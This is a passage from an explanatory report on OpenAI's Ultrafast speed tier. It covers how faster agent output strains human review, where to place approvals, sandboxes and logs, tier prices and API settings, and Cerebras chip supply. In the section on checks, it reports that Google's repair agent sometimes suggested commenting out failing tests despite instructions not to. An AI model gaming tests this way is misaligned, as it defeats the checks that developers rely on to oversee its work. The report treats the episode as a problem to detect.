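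| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 54 | 2,430 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | 300 | 13,500 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 33,750 | 142 |

One minute of output at 750 tokens per second would take more than two hours to read. But Standard already writes ten times as fast as people read, so even before Ultrafast, nobody could supervise an agent by reading everything as it appeared. People who watched code being generated for *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) said they couldn't read very fast output live, and that it was better to let it finish and then read at their own pace.

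The comparison with prose probably understates the problem, since code takes longer to read and a reviewer also has to judge it. But much of what an agent writes is reasoning and intermediate steps that nobody needs to read in full. Reading all 16,000 tokens of the earlier 40-step bug fix would take 50 minutes. If the developer checks only the final change and the test results, and this takes 15 minutes, the job and the check together take 24 minutes on Standard and a little over 19 on Ultrafast.

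### Whether speed helps or strains supervision

Shorter waits could make supervision easier. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were also more likely to say that agents had made their job less satisfying. A developer whose agent finishes in half a minute can run one at a time and still remember the request.

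Other studies also link waiting with divided attention. In *From Tokens to Structure*, participants waiting for slow output drifted to other tabs, and one called staying on a single task "a lot better". *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports that Google developers using an automatic repair agent asked for an estimate of the time remaining so they could decide whether to wait or fix the fault themselves. In the logs behind *Evolving with AI* (2026), AI users returned to their coding window slightly more often each month, while non-users did so less often. Many things besides waiting could explain that, and about as many developers said AI had reduced their switching as said it had increased it.

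Speed may strain supervision because review was already the slow step. An agent that takes 539 seconds per job on Standard can finish nearly seven jobs an hour, but a developer who needs 15 minutes to check each one gets through only four. On Ultrafast the agent can finish almost 14 while the developer still checks four, so the backlog grows by about ten jobs an hour instead of three.

Something similar has happened in real teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but time spent in review rose by 91% and they released software no more often. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Long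 queues also make the checks worse. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the size and number of AI-written changes lead to shallow or missed reviews, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) links time pressure to missed defects.

Approval requests arrive faster too. If the agent in the 40-step job asked for permission every ten steps, it would ask about every 65 seconds on Ultrafast instead of every 135. People already grant many such requests carelessly. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a privileged command, without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents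 did so more often than those who hadn't, so knowing about the risks didn't seem to help.

None of these studies tested a faster tier, and the survey relies on developers' self-reports. Speed probably helps people who use the time it saves to check one job properly, but if they start three more jobs instead, they probably have more to check and less time for each. Since 69% of those surveyed already agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents, a team that adopts Ultrafast without limiting how much work awaits review will probably check less of it.

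### Where to put the checks

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers supervised agents by watching them and stopping them when they went wrong. This works poorly on Ultrafast, which writes a 400-token step in about half a second, compared with about seven seconds on Standard. A command may be running before anyone has read it, so limits on the agent have to be in place before it starts.

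The most basic limit is on what the agent can access. An agent that investigates an outage needs to read logs, but it doesn't need permission to delete them or to change the live system. It can test a fix in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Only 53% of the developers surveyed said they restricted their agents' access.

Within those limits, people should check the plan and the result. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) recommends helping developers spell out a plan before they hand over a task and keeping that plan visible during the work. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones. A fast agent that misread the request can redo the job in minutes, as long as it hasn't done anything irreversible.

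Irreversible steps, such as deploying code, deleting data, moving money or writing to customers, need a person's approval every time. OpenAI's rule that engineers decide on deployment is one example. People are more likely to read each request if few steps need approval. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes quick reviews for routine changes and closer ones for changes to logins, encryption, infrastructure and release pipelines. Each request should also show exactly what will change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands, although careful developers may be more likely both to inspect comparisons and to reject such commands.

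Automatic tests are the only checks that can keep pace with the agent, but it can cheat on them. Google's repair agent sometimes suggested commenting out the failing tests despite clear instructions not to, so its developers are adding a step to detect this. A company should keep its essential tests where the agent can't edit them. OpenAI also uses AI to check work. An automatic security scan checks every pull request and can block it, Sottiaux said in another interview, reported by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo* (2026). For slowdowns in ChatGPT, OpenAI adds an adversarial review, which tries to find fault with the agents' diagnosis. These checks help, but a second model may miss the same problems as the first.

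Such measures don't prevent every failure. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports on a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang, whose team built the advertising product in ChatGPT with agents and no human-written code. The team used layers of tests, sandboxes and batched reviews, but Yang still listed sloppy code and unsafe agent actions among the failures.

Logs matter more when nobody can follow the agent's work live, because people can use them to reconstruct what it did. Only 20% of the developers surveyed recorded or audited their agents' actions. In voice support and online shopping, logs are often the main check on what the model says, since no employee can approve each sentence during a conversation. A company can let the model answer freely, cap the refunds it may grant, pass larger ones to an employee, and have people read a sample of the conversations every day.

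## Comparing speed tiers, prices and settings

Most companies can't buy the 750-token-per-second version of Ultrafast that OpenAI announced in August. The Ultrafast tier they can buy today runs newer models, at least one of them on Nvidia GPUs, and OpenAI has claimed speeds of up to 300 tokens per second for it. Unlike the August version, it has public prices.

### What is on sale

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second. The GPT-6 prices come from *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list as of late November, and the GPT-5.6 Sol prices come from *Pricing*, its September list. All speeds are maximums. A dash marks a detail missing from both the current price list and OpenAI's FAQ on its speed tiers.

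| Model | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast | Claimed Ultrafast speed | Ultrafast chips | Who can use Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | $24 / $120; $48 / $240 from 1 March 2027 | – | – | API customers; $500 Pro plan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | $6 / $30; $12 / $60 from 1 March 2027 | – | – | API customers; $500 Pro plan; $200 Pro plan in Codex |
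| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 | $60 / $300 | 300 tokens per second; 6 times Standard in the API, 8 times in Codex | Nvidia Blackwell | API customers; eligible ChatGPT plans |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | $12 / $60 | 8 times Standard | – | API customers; eligible ChatGPT plans |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | none published | 750 tokens per second; 14 times Standard | Cerebras | Selected API customers |

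Ultrafast normally costs six times as much as Standard, but OpenAI charges only three times as much for the two GPT-6.2 models until the end of February. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same Standard price, so until then GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much on Ultrafast. During the discount, customers have little reason to pay for GPT-6.1 Sol on Ultrafast if GPT-6.2 Sol is as fast and does the job as well.

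It isn't entirely clear whether every API customer can use Ultrafast with GPT-6.2 yet, because OpenAI's FAQ still didn't list the newer models as of early December. The FAQ is probably out of date, but it's safer for a company to send a test request before planning around these models.

The GPT-5.6 Sol prices in the table were promotional. In July, OpenAI charged $10 and $60 for Fast mode and $5 and $30 for Standard. The promotion was due to run until 30 November, so the July prices have presumably returned.

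### From the August preview to GPT-6.2

On 30 July, OpenAI sped up Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not lower Sol's price. The same day, it cut prices for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra.

The Ultrafast preview followed two weeks later. *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview* (2026), a guide for Codex users, noted that OpenAI had disclosed no list price, multiple of the Standard rate or volume terms for it. The September price list had Standard, Batch, Flex and Fast rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still no Ultrafast rate.

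OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a general release of that version or an end to the preview. The customers it selected may still have access under private contracts. Anyone else who needs 750 tokens per second would have to ask OpenAI whether it still accepts new customers, and should get the price and a minimum speed in writing.

On 29 September OpenAI opened Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra, this time on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and with a maximum speed of 300 tokens per second, 40% of the August figure. "Ultrafast" therefore refers to a price class and doesn't guarantee a particular speed or chip.

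OpenAI claimed that Ultrafast ran at up to eight times the Standard speed in Codex and six times in the API. If its maximum is 300 tokens per second in both, Standard was running at about 38 in Codex and 50 in the API. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Vercel, which routes requests to many models, showed Standard at 47 tokens per second in September. This is close to the API estimate and suggests that the "six times" claim was fair.

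Vercel also showed a 3.4-second wait before the response began. If Ultrafast has the same wait, a 3,000-token answer takes 13.4 seconds instead of 67, which is five times as fast.

OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Sol to the tier on 8 October, at up to eight times the Standard speed. OpenAI's price list and FAQ don't say which chips serve the model. The chips are probably Nvidia GPUs too, because the model's reported maximum in Codex is also 300 tokens per second. A cheaper model on Cerebras wafers would probably have come closer to the 750 tokens per second that GPT-5.6 Sol reached.

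The GPT-6.2 models followed on 17 November. Early testers had mixed experiences, so anyone drawn by the introductory price would do well to try the models on real work first. Keverenge reports that some testers found the models got stuck in unproductive loops or gave up too early. Sottiaux replied that OpenAI had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, which some reviewers may have missed.

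### How GPUs reach 300 tokens per second

Nvidia and OpenAI attribute the speed mainly to better software, much of it written with the help of OpenAI's own models. Philippe Tillet, OpenAI's inference lead, said that Astra can write high-performance kernels for Nvidia's chips (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, said the company had also used internal models to optimise inference.

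This explanation is plausible because launch delays were the main reason the H100 used so little of its bandwidth in the tests described earlier, and kernels that do more per launch would recover some of that bandwidth. But Harris works for Nvidia, and the post doesn't break down the gain. It also leaves out how many GPUs serve one copy of Astra, how many responses share them, and whether the service uses speculative decoding.

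For GPUs, 300 tokens per second is a much easier target than 750, as the hypothetical model from the hardware section shows. At 300 tokens per second, each token has to be generated in 3.33 milliseconds. Exchanges between GPUs take 1.43 milliseconds at the slower of the two published estimates, which leaves 1.9 milliseconds to read the 150 GB of active weights. Reading them in that time requires about 79 terabytes per second, the combined bandwidth of roughly ten Blackwell GPUs, and the model would need more GPUs than that just to fit in memory.

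Neither company explains why the tier costs six times as much as Standard. The most likely reason is batching. To keep each response fast, OpenAI probably has to spread the model over more GPUs and run fewer responses on them at once, which raises the hardware cost per token. OpenAI's own costs may not be six times higher, though, and the introductory rate for GPT-6.2 suggests that it has some room to charge less.

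### Fast mode

Fast mode, the intermediate option, costs twice as much as Standard for GPT-5.6 Sol and for all four GPT-6 models in the table, and OpenAI advertises up to 2.5 times the speed.

Fast mode's rules are also better documented. It handles images as Standard does and gives the same discount on cached input, but customers can't use it with fine-tuned models or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). Eligible enterprise customers can get credits if GPT-5.6 Sol runs slower than promised, and the July terms also promised them 99.9% uptime. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer and more expensive, has no speed guarantee in Fast mode.

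In September, both models cost more for long prompts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, long-context input cost twice as much and output one and a half times as much, which came to $16 for input and $60 for output in Fast mode. OpenAI's July page defined long context as more than 272,000 tokens. The late-November list shows a single rate for each GPT-6 model.

### Ultrafast in ChatGPT subscriptions

Individuals can get Ultrafast without the API through some versions of ChatGPT's Pro subscription, which costs $100, $200 or $500 a month. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which cites an OpenAI help article, the $500 version includes Ultrafast for both GPT-6.2 models, while the $200 version includes it only for Sol in Codex. Plus, $100 Pro and Business don't include it.

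Subscribers on the $200 plan didn't get access until 17 November. OpenAI also offers Ultrafast to "eligible" workspaces. It works in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, which takes on whole projects, but not in ordinary chat, where the GPT-6.2 models aren't available. On Enterprise plans, GPT-6.2 is off by default until the workspace owner enables it.

API prices give a rough idea of how much usage would justify the $500 plan. A job with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $7.20 on GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, so $500 would pay for 69 such jobs a month, or about three per working day. From March, $500 will pay for 34. The comparison also depends on the plan's usage limits, which OpenAI sets separately from the API's. Before subscribing, a heavy user would need to know how quickly Ultrafast uses up the allowance.

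### What an hour saved costs

The same job costs much less on GPT-6.1 Sol. On Standard, 200,000 uncached input tokens cost $0.40 and 20,000 output tokens cost $0.20, for a total of $0.60. On Ultrafast the total is $3.60. Dividing the extra cost by the time saved puts the tiers on one scale:

cost per hour saved = 3,600 × extra cost in dollars ÷ seconds saved

The table assumes that Standard writes 50 tokens per second and that the other tiers reach their maximum multiples of 2.5 and 8.

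| Tier | Cost of the job | Writing time | Cost per hour saved, compared with Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.60 | 400 s | – |
| Fast | $1.20 | 160 s | $9 |
| Ultrafast | $3.60 | 50 s | $31 |

Ultrafast costs $31 per hour saved, which is less than almost any software engineer's time, but Fast mode saves most of that time at a much lower price. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast costs another $2.40 and saves 110 more seconds, or $79 per hour saved. Fast mode is an easy choice whenever someone is waiting, while Ultrafast is harder to justify without a more pressing reason, such as an outage or a customer on the phone.

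The cost of each hour saved depends heavily on Standard's speed. If Standard wrote 100 tokens per second and Ultrafast were still eight times as fast, the cost would be $62 instead of $31. Ultrafast's exact speed matters less, because a drop from 400 to 300 tokens per second would raise the cost only from $31 to $32.

OpenAI charges six times as much for input in Ultrafast mode, but has not said that the mode reads input any faster. In the example, input accounts for $2 of the $3 premium. With almost no input, each hour saved would cost about $10. A long prompt with a short answer is about the worst use of Ultrafast. If the model read the same 200,000 tokens and wrote only a 500-token answer, Ultrafast would save less than nine seconds for an extra $2.03, or more than $800 per hour saved.

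Caching reduces this problem. Cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal input price on every tier of GPT-6.1 Sol. If 96% of the 200,000 input tokens came from the cache, as in the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the cost per hour saved would fall from $31 to $12. The $12 excludes the charge for storing text in the cache, which on Ultrafast is $15 per million tokens for 30 minutes and $30 for 12 hours.

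Agents lose much of that benefit because they resend the whole conversation at every step. Suppose the agent in the earlier 40-step bug fix, which writes 16,000 tokens, sends an average of 50,000 input tokens per step, or two million in all. With 96% of them cached, the job costs $0.51 on Standard and $3.07 on Ultrafast. The extra $2.56 saves 280 seconds, which works out to about $33 per hour saved. Long conversations therefore make Ultrafast expensive even when the cache works well. Trimming old tool results saves six times as much on Ultrafast as on Standard.

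The choice of model can matter more than the choice of tier:

- **GPT-6.2 Sol** costs $1.80 for the original job on Ultrafast. At the same speeds, an hour saved would cost $12 until the end of February and $31 from 1 March. A company deciding on a long-term design should use the March price.
- **GPT-6 Astra** costs $3 on Standard and $18 on Ultrafast. At 50 and 300 tokens per second, each hour saved costs $162.

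These figures hold only if every model uses the same number of tokens. OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, which would save time and money on any tier. The fairest comparison is of the total cost and time to finish a job, including failed attempts.

OpenAI also offers discounts to customers who can wait. Batch costs half as much as Standard, so the original job would cost $0.30 on GPT-6.1 Sol, a twelfth of the Ultrafast price. For GPT-6.2 Sol and some other models, customers can also get 30% off the Standard price for background requests if they accept a two-hour completion window, or 40% off if they accept eight hours. These discounted options are a better fit for the overnight work that gains least from Ultrafast.

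### Rival offers

Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8, which had a waitlist, offers the same speed-up as OpenAI's Fast mode and runs at an estimated 158 tokens per second. At 300 tokens per second, the version of Ultrafast that companies can buy now would be less than twice as fast, so differences in how many tokens the models use could decide which finishes first. The fivefold lead over Anthropic's mode that *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reported for Cerebras doesn't apply to this version.

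Open models on specialised chips are far faster. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives speeds of up to 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on Groq chips and 2,100 to 2,500 for Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras chips. These numbers need some caution, because Hart credits the new CS-4 with the Llama speed, but Cerebras was already advertising 2,100 tokens per second for a similar Llama model on the CS-3 in 2024.

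Both models are also small, with 31 billion and 70 billion parameters. They suit narrow tasks such as extracting fields from a form, where they would compete with OpenAI's Luna models. Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter open model that Cerebras also runs, is a closer rival to Sol. However, the 200,000-token job in the cost example would exceed the limit that Cerebras's public service had in May.

### Requesting a tier

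A developer chooses the tier separately for each API request, with the `service_tier` parameter:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.1-sol",
  "service_tier": "ultrafast",
  "input": "Find the cause of this error."
}
```

The value for Fast mode is `fast` or its older name, `priority`. Fast mode works with both of OpenAI's main text interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions. OpenAI directs customers to Responses for Ultrafast, so an older application built on Chat Completions will probably need changes to use Ultrafast.

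Requests can also include an `OpenAI-Service-Tier` header. OpenAI required both the header and the parameter when Ultrafast covered only GPT-6 Astra, and some code written then will still send the header. It is now optional, but if included, it must match the parameter. It accepts only `fast` and `ultrafast`, so a program that switches a request back to Standard has to remove the header.

An administrator can make Fast mode the default for a whole project. Requests that don't specify a tier then gradually move to Fast, and their price doubles without any change to the code. This setting is a good first thing to check if a company's bill rises unexpectedly.

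The reasoning setting also affects speed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't switch reasoning off, so their lowest setting is `low`. In a voice call, some reasoning may therefore come before the reply even on Ultrafast. Applications can change the setting mid-conversation without losing the cached prompt. Lowering it for routine follow-ups saves time and tokens on every tier, so it is worth trying before paying six times the price.

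Processing location can also limit the choice. OpenAI offers GPT-6.1 Sol on Ultrafast with processing in the United States, the EU or anywhere in the world. GPT-6 Astra has no EU option on either Fast or Ultrafast mode. Regional processing costs 10% more, which raises the $3.60 job to $3.96.

### Confirming which tier answered

The `service_tier` field in the response shows which tier was used. Standard appears as `default`. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, Fast appears as `priority`, even if the customer asked for `fast`.

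A response marked `default` doesn't prove that OpenAI downgraded the request, because the application may have requested Standard. The program should therefore save the requested tier next to the one in the response. The project's current settings don't reliably show which settings applied to an old request, because someone may have changed them since. The usage dashboard can group requests by service tier to show totals, and by line item to show the cost.

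### When traffic rises too quickly

OpenAI may process some Fast requests at Standard speed, and charge the Standard price for them, when Fast mode is already running slowly and the customer's traffic is rising too fast. OpenAI says this is rare.

As a rule of thumb, customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, traffic takes an hour to grow from one million to five million tokens per minute, and an hour and a half to pass ten million. If cached tokens count towards the one-million threshold, it would take only about ten requests per minute of the median size in SemiAnalysis's coding-agent data to reach it.

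All of a company's projects count towards the same limit, so one team's data-processing job can slow down another team's support line. OpenAI advises against running large batch jobs on Fast mode for this reason. It also suggests moving traffic to a new model over several hours. Customers who often hit the limit can reserve capacity in advance by buying Scale Tier, but requests beyond that capacity don't move to Fast mode automatically.

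A gradual increase is easy to arrange for a planned launch but much harder for the live uses for which OpenAI recommends fast answers, because an outage or a sudden sale brings an unexpected surge. A voice or shopping application should be able to cope with Standard speed for a while, for example by lowering the reasoning setting or giving shorter answers.

These rules don't automatically apply to Ultrafast. OpenAI says its Fast mode guidance on prices, rate limits and policies covers only requests marked `fast`, and it has a separate guide for Ultrafast, where customers can check the limits. An overloaded Ultrafast request may not fall back to Standard at the Standard price. The FAQ gives no minimum speed for Ultrafast. It is safer for an application to set its own time limit on each request and retry on Fast if Ultrafast fails or takes too long.

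## Judging whether enough chips will be available

Retrying on Fast helps when Ultrafast is overloaded for a few minutes, but not when a company needs 750 tokens per second and can't get access to Ultrafast at all. OpenAI made wider access depend on capacity, so the number of customers it can admit depends on how many running Cerebras systems it can use. Capacity also grows in large steps, since one copy of a model like Sol may need around 70 wafers.

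### The supply agreement

OpenAI and Cerebras agreed on 750 megawatts of computing capacity, a figure that matches Sol's 750 tokens per second only by coincidence. Data-centre companies measure capacity in megawatts because electricity and cooling limit how many machines a site can run. OpenAI (2026) said in its January announcement that the capacity would come online in several stages through 2028, but gave no size or date for any stage.

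Cerebras hosts the systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Cerebras therefore has to find buildings and electricity as well as make the processors.

The reported value of the deal has doubled. In January, people familiar with the terms told Bloomberg it was worth more than $10 billion. In its first-quarter results, published in June, Cerebras (2026) valued it at more than $20 billion. Both figures were for 750 megawatts, so the higher one doesn't mean more capacity for OpenAI's customers.

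OpenAI also has warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares. According to Claw Times, a small news site, they vest fully only if OpenAI buys two gigawatts of computing power, more than two and a half times the agreed amount. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to buy more but doesn't oblige it to.

Cerebras received a working capital loan of $1.005 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. It offset $21.6 million of customer bills against the loan that quarter, so the lender is evidently a customer, presumably OpenAI. At the end of March it still owed $983 million, of which it classed $621 million as due within a year. If OpenAI is the lender, it has a strong interest in Cerebras finishing the data centres.

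### What Cerebras had delivered by November

Cerebras reported core revenue of $230.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. Core revenue excludes some costs that Cerebras passes on to customers and the accounting charge for warrants (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). Its backlog of signed but unfulfilled orders rose from $25 billion in August to $26 billion.

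*OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue, or about $79 million if the percentage applies to core revenue. OpenAI's share of future orders is probably much larger. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, said only that OpenAI accounted for a significant part of the backlog, but if the backlog includes the whole $20 billion agreement, OpenAI's share is more than three-quarters.

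The revenue also gives a very rough idea of how much capacity OpenAI had. OpenAI was paying $79 million a quarter, or about $314 million a year. If $20 billion buys three to five years of the full 750 megawatts, that capacity would cost $4 billion to $6.7 billion a year. OpenAI was therefore paying for roughly 35 to 60 megawatts, or 5–8% of the total. The length of service is a guess and the price per megawatt may vary, but OpenAI almost certainly had only a small part of the capacity it had ordered.

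On the November earnings call, Feldman said that the first OpenAI capacity was behind schedule because of delays in contracts for data-centre space, according to the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 (2026). This is the best available explanation for why access to the Cerebras version has stayed so limited, although Feldman was talking about OpenAI's capacity in general, not Ultrafast.

The delay hasn't held back Cerebras's overall sales. In August, Cerebras (2026) raised its forecast of full-year core revenue to $880–890 million. By November it had raised it again, to $940–960 million, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

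Cerebras expects cloud revenue to be flat in the fourth quarter because it is short of data-centre space. Yet it forecasts total core revenue of $310 million to $330 million for that quarter, according to EconoTimes, which is at least $79 million more than in the third quarter. Nearly all of that growth would have to come from selling machines to customers. OpenAI uses systems that Cerebras hosts, so Cerebras could have a record quarter and add almost no capacity for Ultrafast.

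### How soon more capacity could arrive

Most of the revenue from Cerebras's backlog is years away. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reports that the company had $24.6 billion of unfulfilled orders at the end of 2025 and expected to turn 15% of them into revenue in 2026 and 2027. That is about $3.7 billion over two years, which is consistent with the company's targets of roughly $950 million this year and three times as much next year.

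The other 85%, about $21 billion, would come in 2028 or later. The machines should arrive earlier than the revenue, because a system that starts running in late 2027 earns most of its revenue after that year. Even so, a company planning a product for the first half of 2027 shouldn't assume the full 750 megawatts will be available.

Other customers want Cerebras systems too. Microsoft signed an agreement in October, and Feldman expects revenue from it to start in the first quarter of 2027. Amazon Web Services (AWS) plans to offer Cerebras inference through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, in the same quarter, according to *Cerebras电话会* (杨, 2026), a report on the August earnings call. Cerebras also has a deal with Oracle.

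Wheatley infers from OpenAI's large share of the backlog that other customers don't have to wait as long. This may be true of companies that buy machines for their own data centres, but customers of Cerebras's cloud need the same scarce data-centre space as OpenAI.

Cerebras could also serve more customers with the wafers it already has. In the combined systems described earlier, GPUs process the prompts, which leaves the wafers more time to generate responses. In August the company said that adding AMD's Helios racks would raise total output fivefold at the same speed per response, and that it expected to deploy a GPU-based system of this kind in the fourth quarter. A fivefold gain would probably expand access more in the next few months than any new building would.

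On 1 December, Cerebras announced a similar system with NVIDIA, its main competitor. NVIDIA supplies racks of its GB300 GPUs to read the prompts, and the companies say the system will be available in Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year. An operator can move the GPUs to other work when fewer prompts arrive, which partly answers the earlier objection that buyers must fix the ratio of the two kinds of hardware in advance. However, Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) points out that the announcement included no benchmarks, power figures or named customers. Buyers can't yet tell how much capacity the system will add, or whether OpenAI will use it.

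### Is OpenAI moving away from Cerebras?

The August preview is stronger evidence that Cerebras's technology works than a laboratory demonstration would be, even without an outside measurement of the speed. Many wafers have to work together to run a model of Sol's size, and OpenAI judged the result good enough to offer to selected customers.

Feldman said in November that OpenAI's business with Cerebras had grown from the second quarter to the third and should grow further, 新浪财经 reported. He said this on the same call as the news of the delay. Both can be true, because a service can grow from a small base and still be behind schedule.

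But OpenAI put the Ultrafast tier of its next flagship model on Nvidia GPUs, where it runs at less than half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. It then did the same with GPT-6.1 Sol, according to 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%*, which cites CNBC. OpenAI's price list doesn't make this clear. Investors feared that Cerebras was losing its most important customer, and its shares fell 20% in a week.

OpenAI has publicly explained only why Nvidia's chips suit Astra. Tillet, its inference lead, said in Harris's post on Nvidia's blog that Nvidia's tools and documentation had helped OpenAI make its models exceptionally good at programming Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. He called the hardware "compelling across the full frontier of latency, throughput and cost". He didn't say that Cerebras systems were too scarce, too expensive or unable to run Astra.

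Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the speculation in October by calling Cerebras a close partner and saying the two companies were still working together at the frontier of speed. Cerebras shares rose by more than 10% at one point on the next trading day. Altman's statement makes an outright break unlikely, but he gave no date for a GPT-6 model on Cerebras chips.

Analysts at the bank Citi thought it was too early to conclude much from the choice. They said AI labs first launch their newest models on in-house chips and later move them to outside services such as Cerebras's cloud. The timing fits GPT-5.6 Sol, whose Cerebras preview came five weeks after its general release, although OpenAI's Nvidia GPUs aren't in-house chips in the usual sense.

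This explanation gets weaker the longer Astra goes without a Cerebras version. Three months after Astra's release, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced one. It hasn't named the chips for the GPT-6.2 models in its price list or FAQ, so one of those models could already be running on Cerebras. In September, the Chinese financial site that published both of 杨's articles reported that OpenAI was considering a $500 subscription that might use Cerebras capacity. OpenAI now sells a $500 plan with Ultrafast, but how fast that mode is and which chips it uses are still unclear.

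A buyer would make much the same decision under either reading. Cerebras can probably run large OpenAI models for years to come. But OpenAI has shown that it will sell a slower service on other chips under the same name, so a strong partnership between the companies doesn't guarantee any particular customer 750 tokens per second.

### Money could also slow the build-out

On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter revenue target. Prior adds that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as in September. Cerebras shares fell almost 18% on 4 December to close at $105.36, below their May IPO price of $185.

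The 750-megawatt agreement still stands if OpenAI misses a revenue target. Weaker demand could make access easier for a while, but it also makes OpenAI less likely to order the extra capacity it needs to receive all its warrants, and it could lead OpenAI to ask for later deliveries.

The share price matters mainly because data centres are expensive to build and fill. Feldman said in November that Cerebras was looking at ways to finance its growth. It would have to sell about 76% more shares at the new price than at $185 to raise the same amount. It could also borrow. The $6.4 billion it raised in May makes an immediate shortage of money unlikely, and data-centre space is the more pressing problem for now.

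### A buyer's checklist

1. **Get the capacity terms in writing.** The contract should state the model, the start date, how many tokens per minute the company can use at its busiest time, and a minimum output speed. It should also define how to measure that speed and what OpenAI owes if it falls short. "Access to Ultrafast" isn't enough.

2. **Pay only once the capacity is running.** The first OpenAI capacity is already late, so a customer shouldn't commit to monthly payments from a date that depends on an unfinished data centre.

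3. **Ask how long the service will last.** GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model for only three weeks after the preview. The contract should say how much notice OpenAI has to give before it withdraws the model or moves it to slower chips, and whether the customer can then leave without a penalty.

4. **Test the fallback with real traffic.** Switch the application to Fast during a busy hour, and then to Standard. The Standard test matters because a sudden move to Fast may end up at Standard speed. An open model from another provider can serve as a further backup if it passes the same quality tests.

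5. **Limit the work to what a slower tier can finish.** Ignoring the initial wait, a ten-second limit allows 7,500 tokens at 750 per second, 3,000 at 300, 1,340 at Fast's implied maximum and 540 at Standard's implied speed. The application should have a shorter version of each task ready, such as a brief answer now and a full report later.

6. **Don't build a product that works only at 750 tokens per second.** During development, slow the output to 300 and then to 54 tokens per second and let people use it. If the product becomes less pleasant, Ultrafast is a useful extra. If it becomes useless, the company is relying on a preview with no public price, no promised speed and no date for wider access.

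7. **Watch cloud revenue and deliveries.** When Cerebras reports its fourth-quarter results early next year, look for growth in its cloud business and for confirmation that the first OpenAI capacity is running. Total revenue can rise on hardware sales alone, and a new partnership adds nothing for OpenAI's customers until OpenAI uses it.
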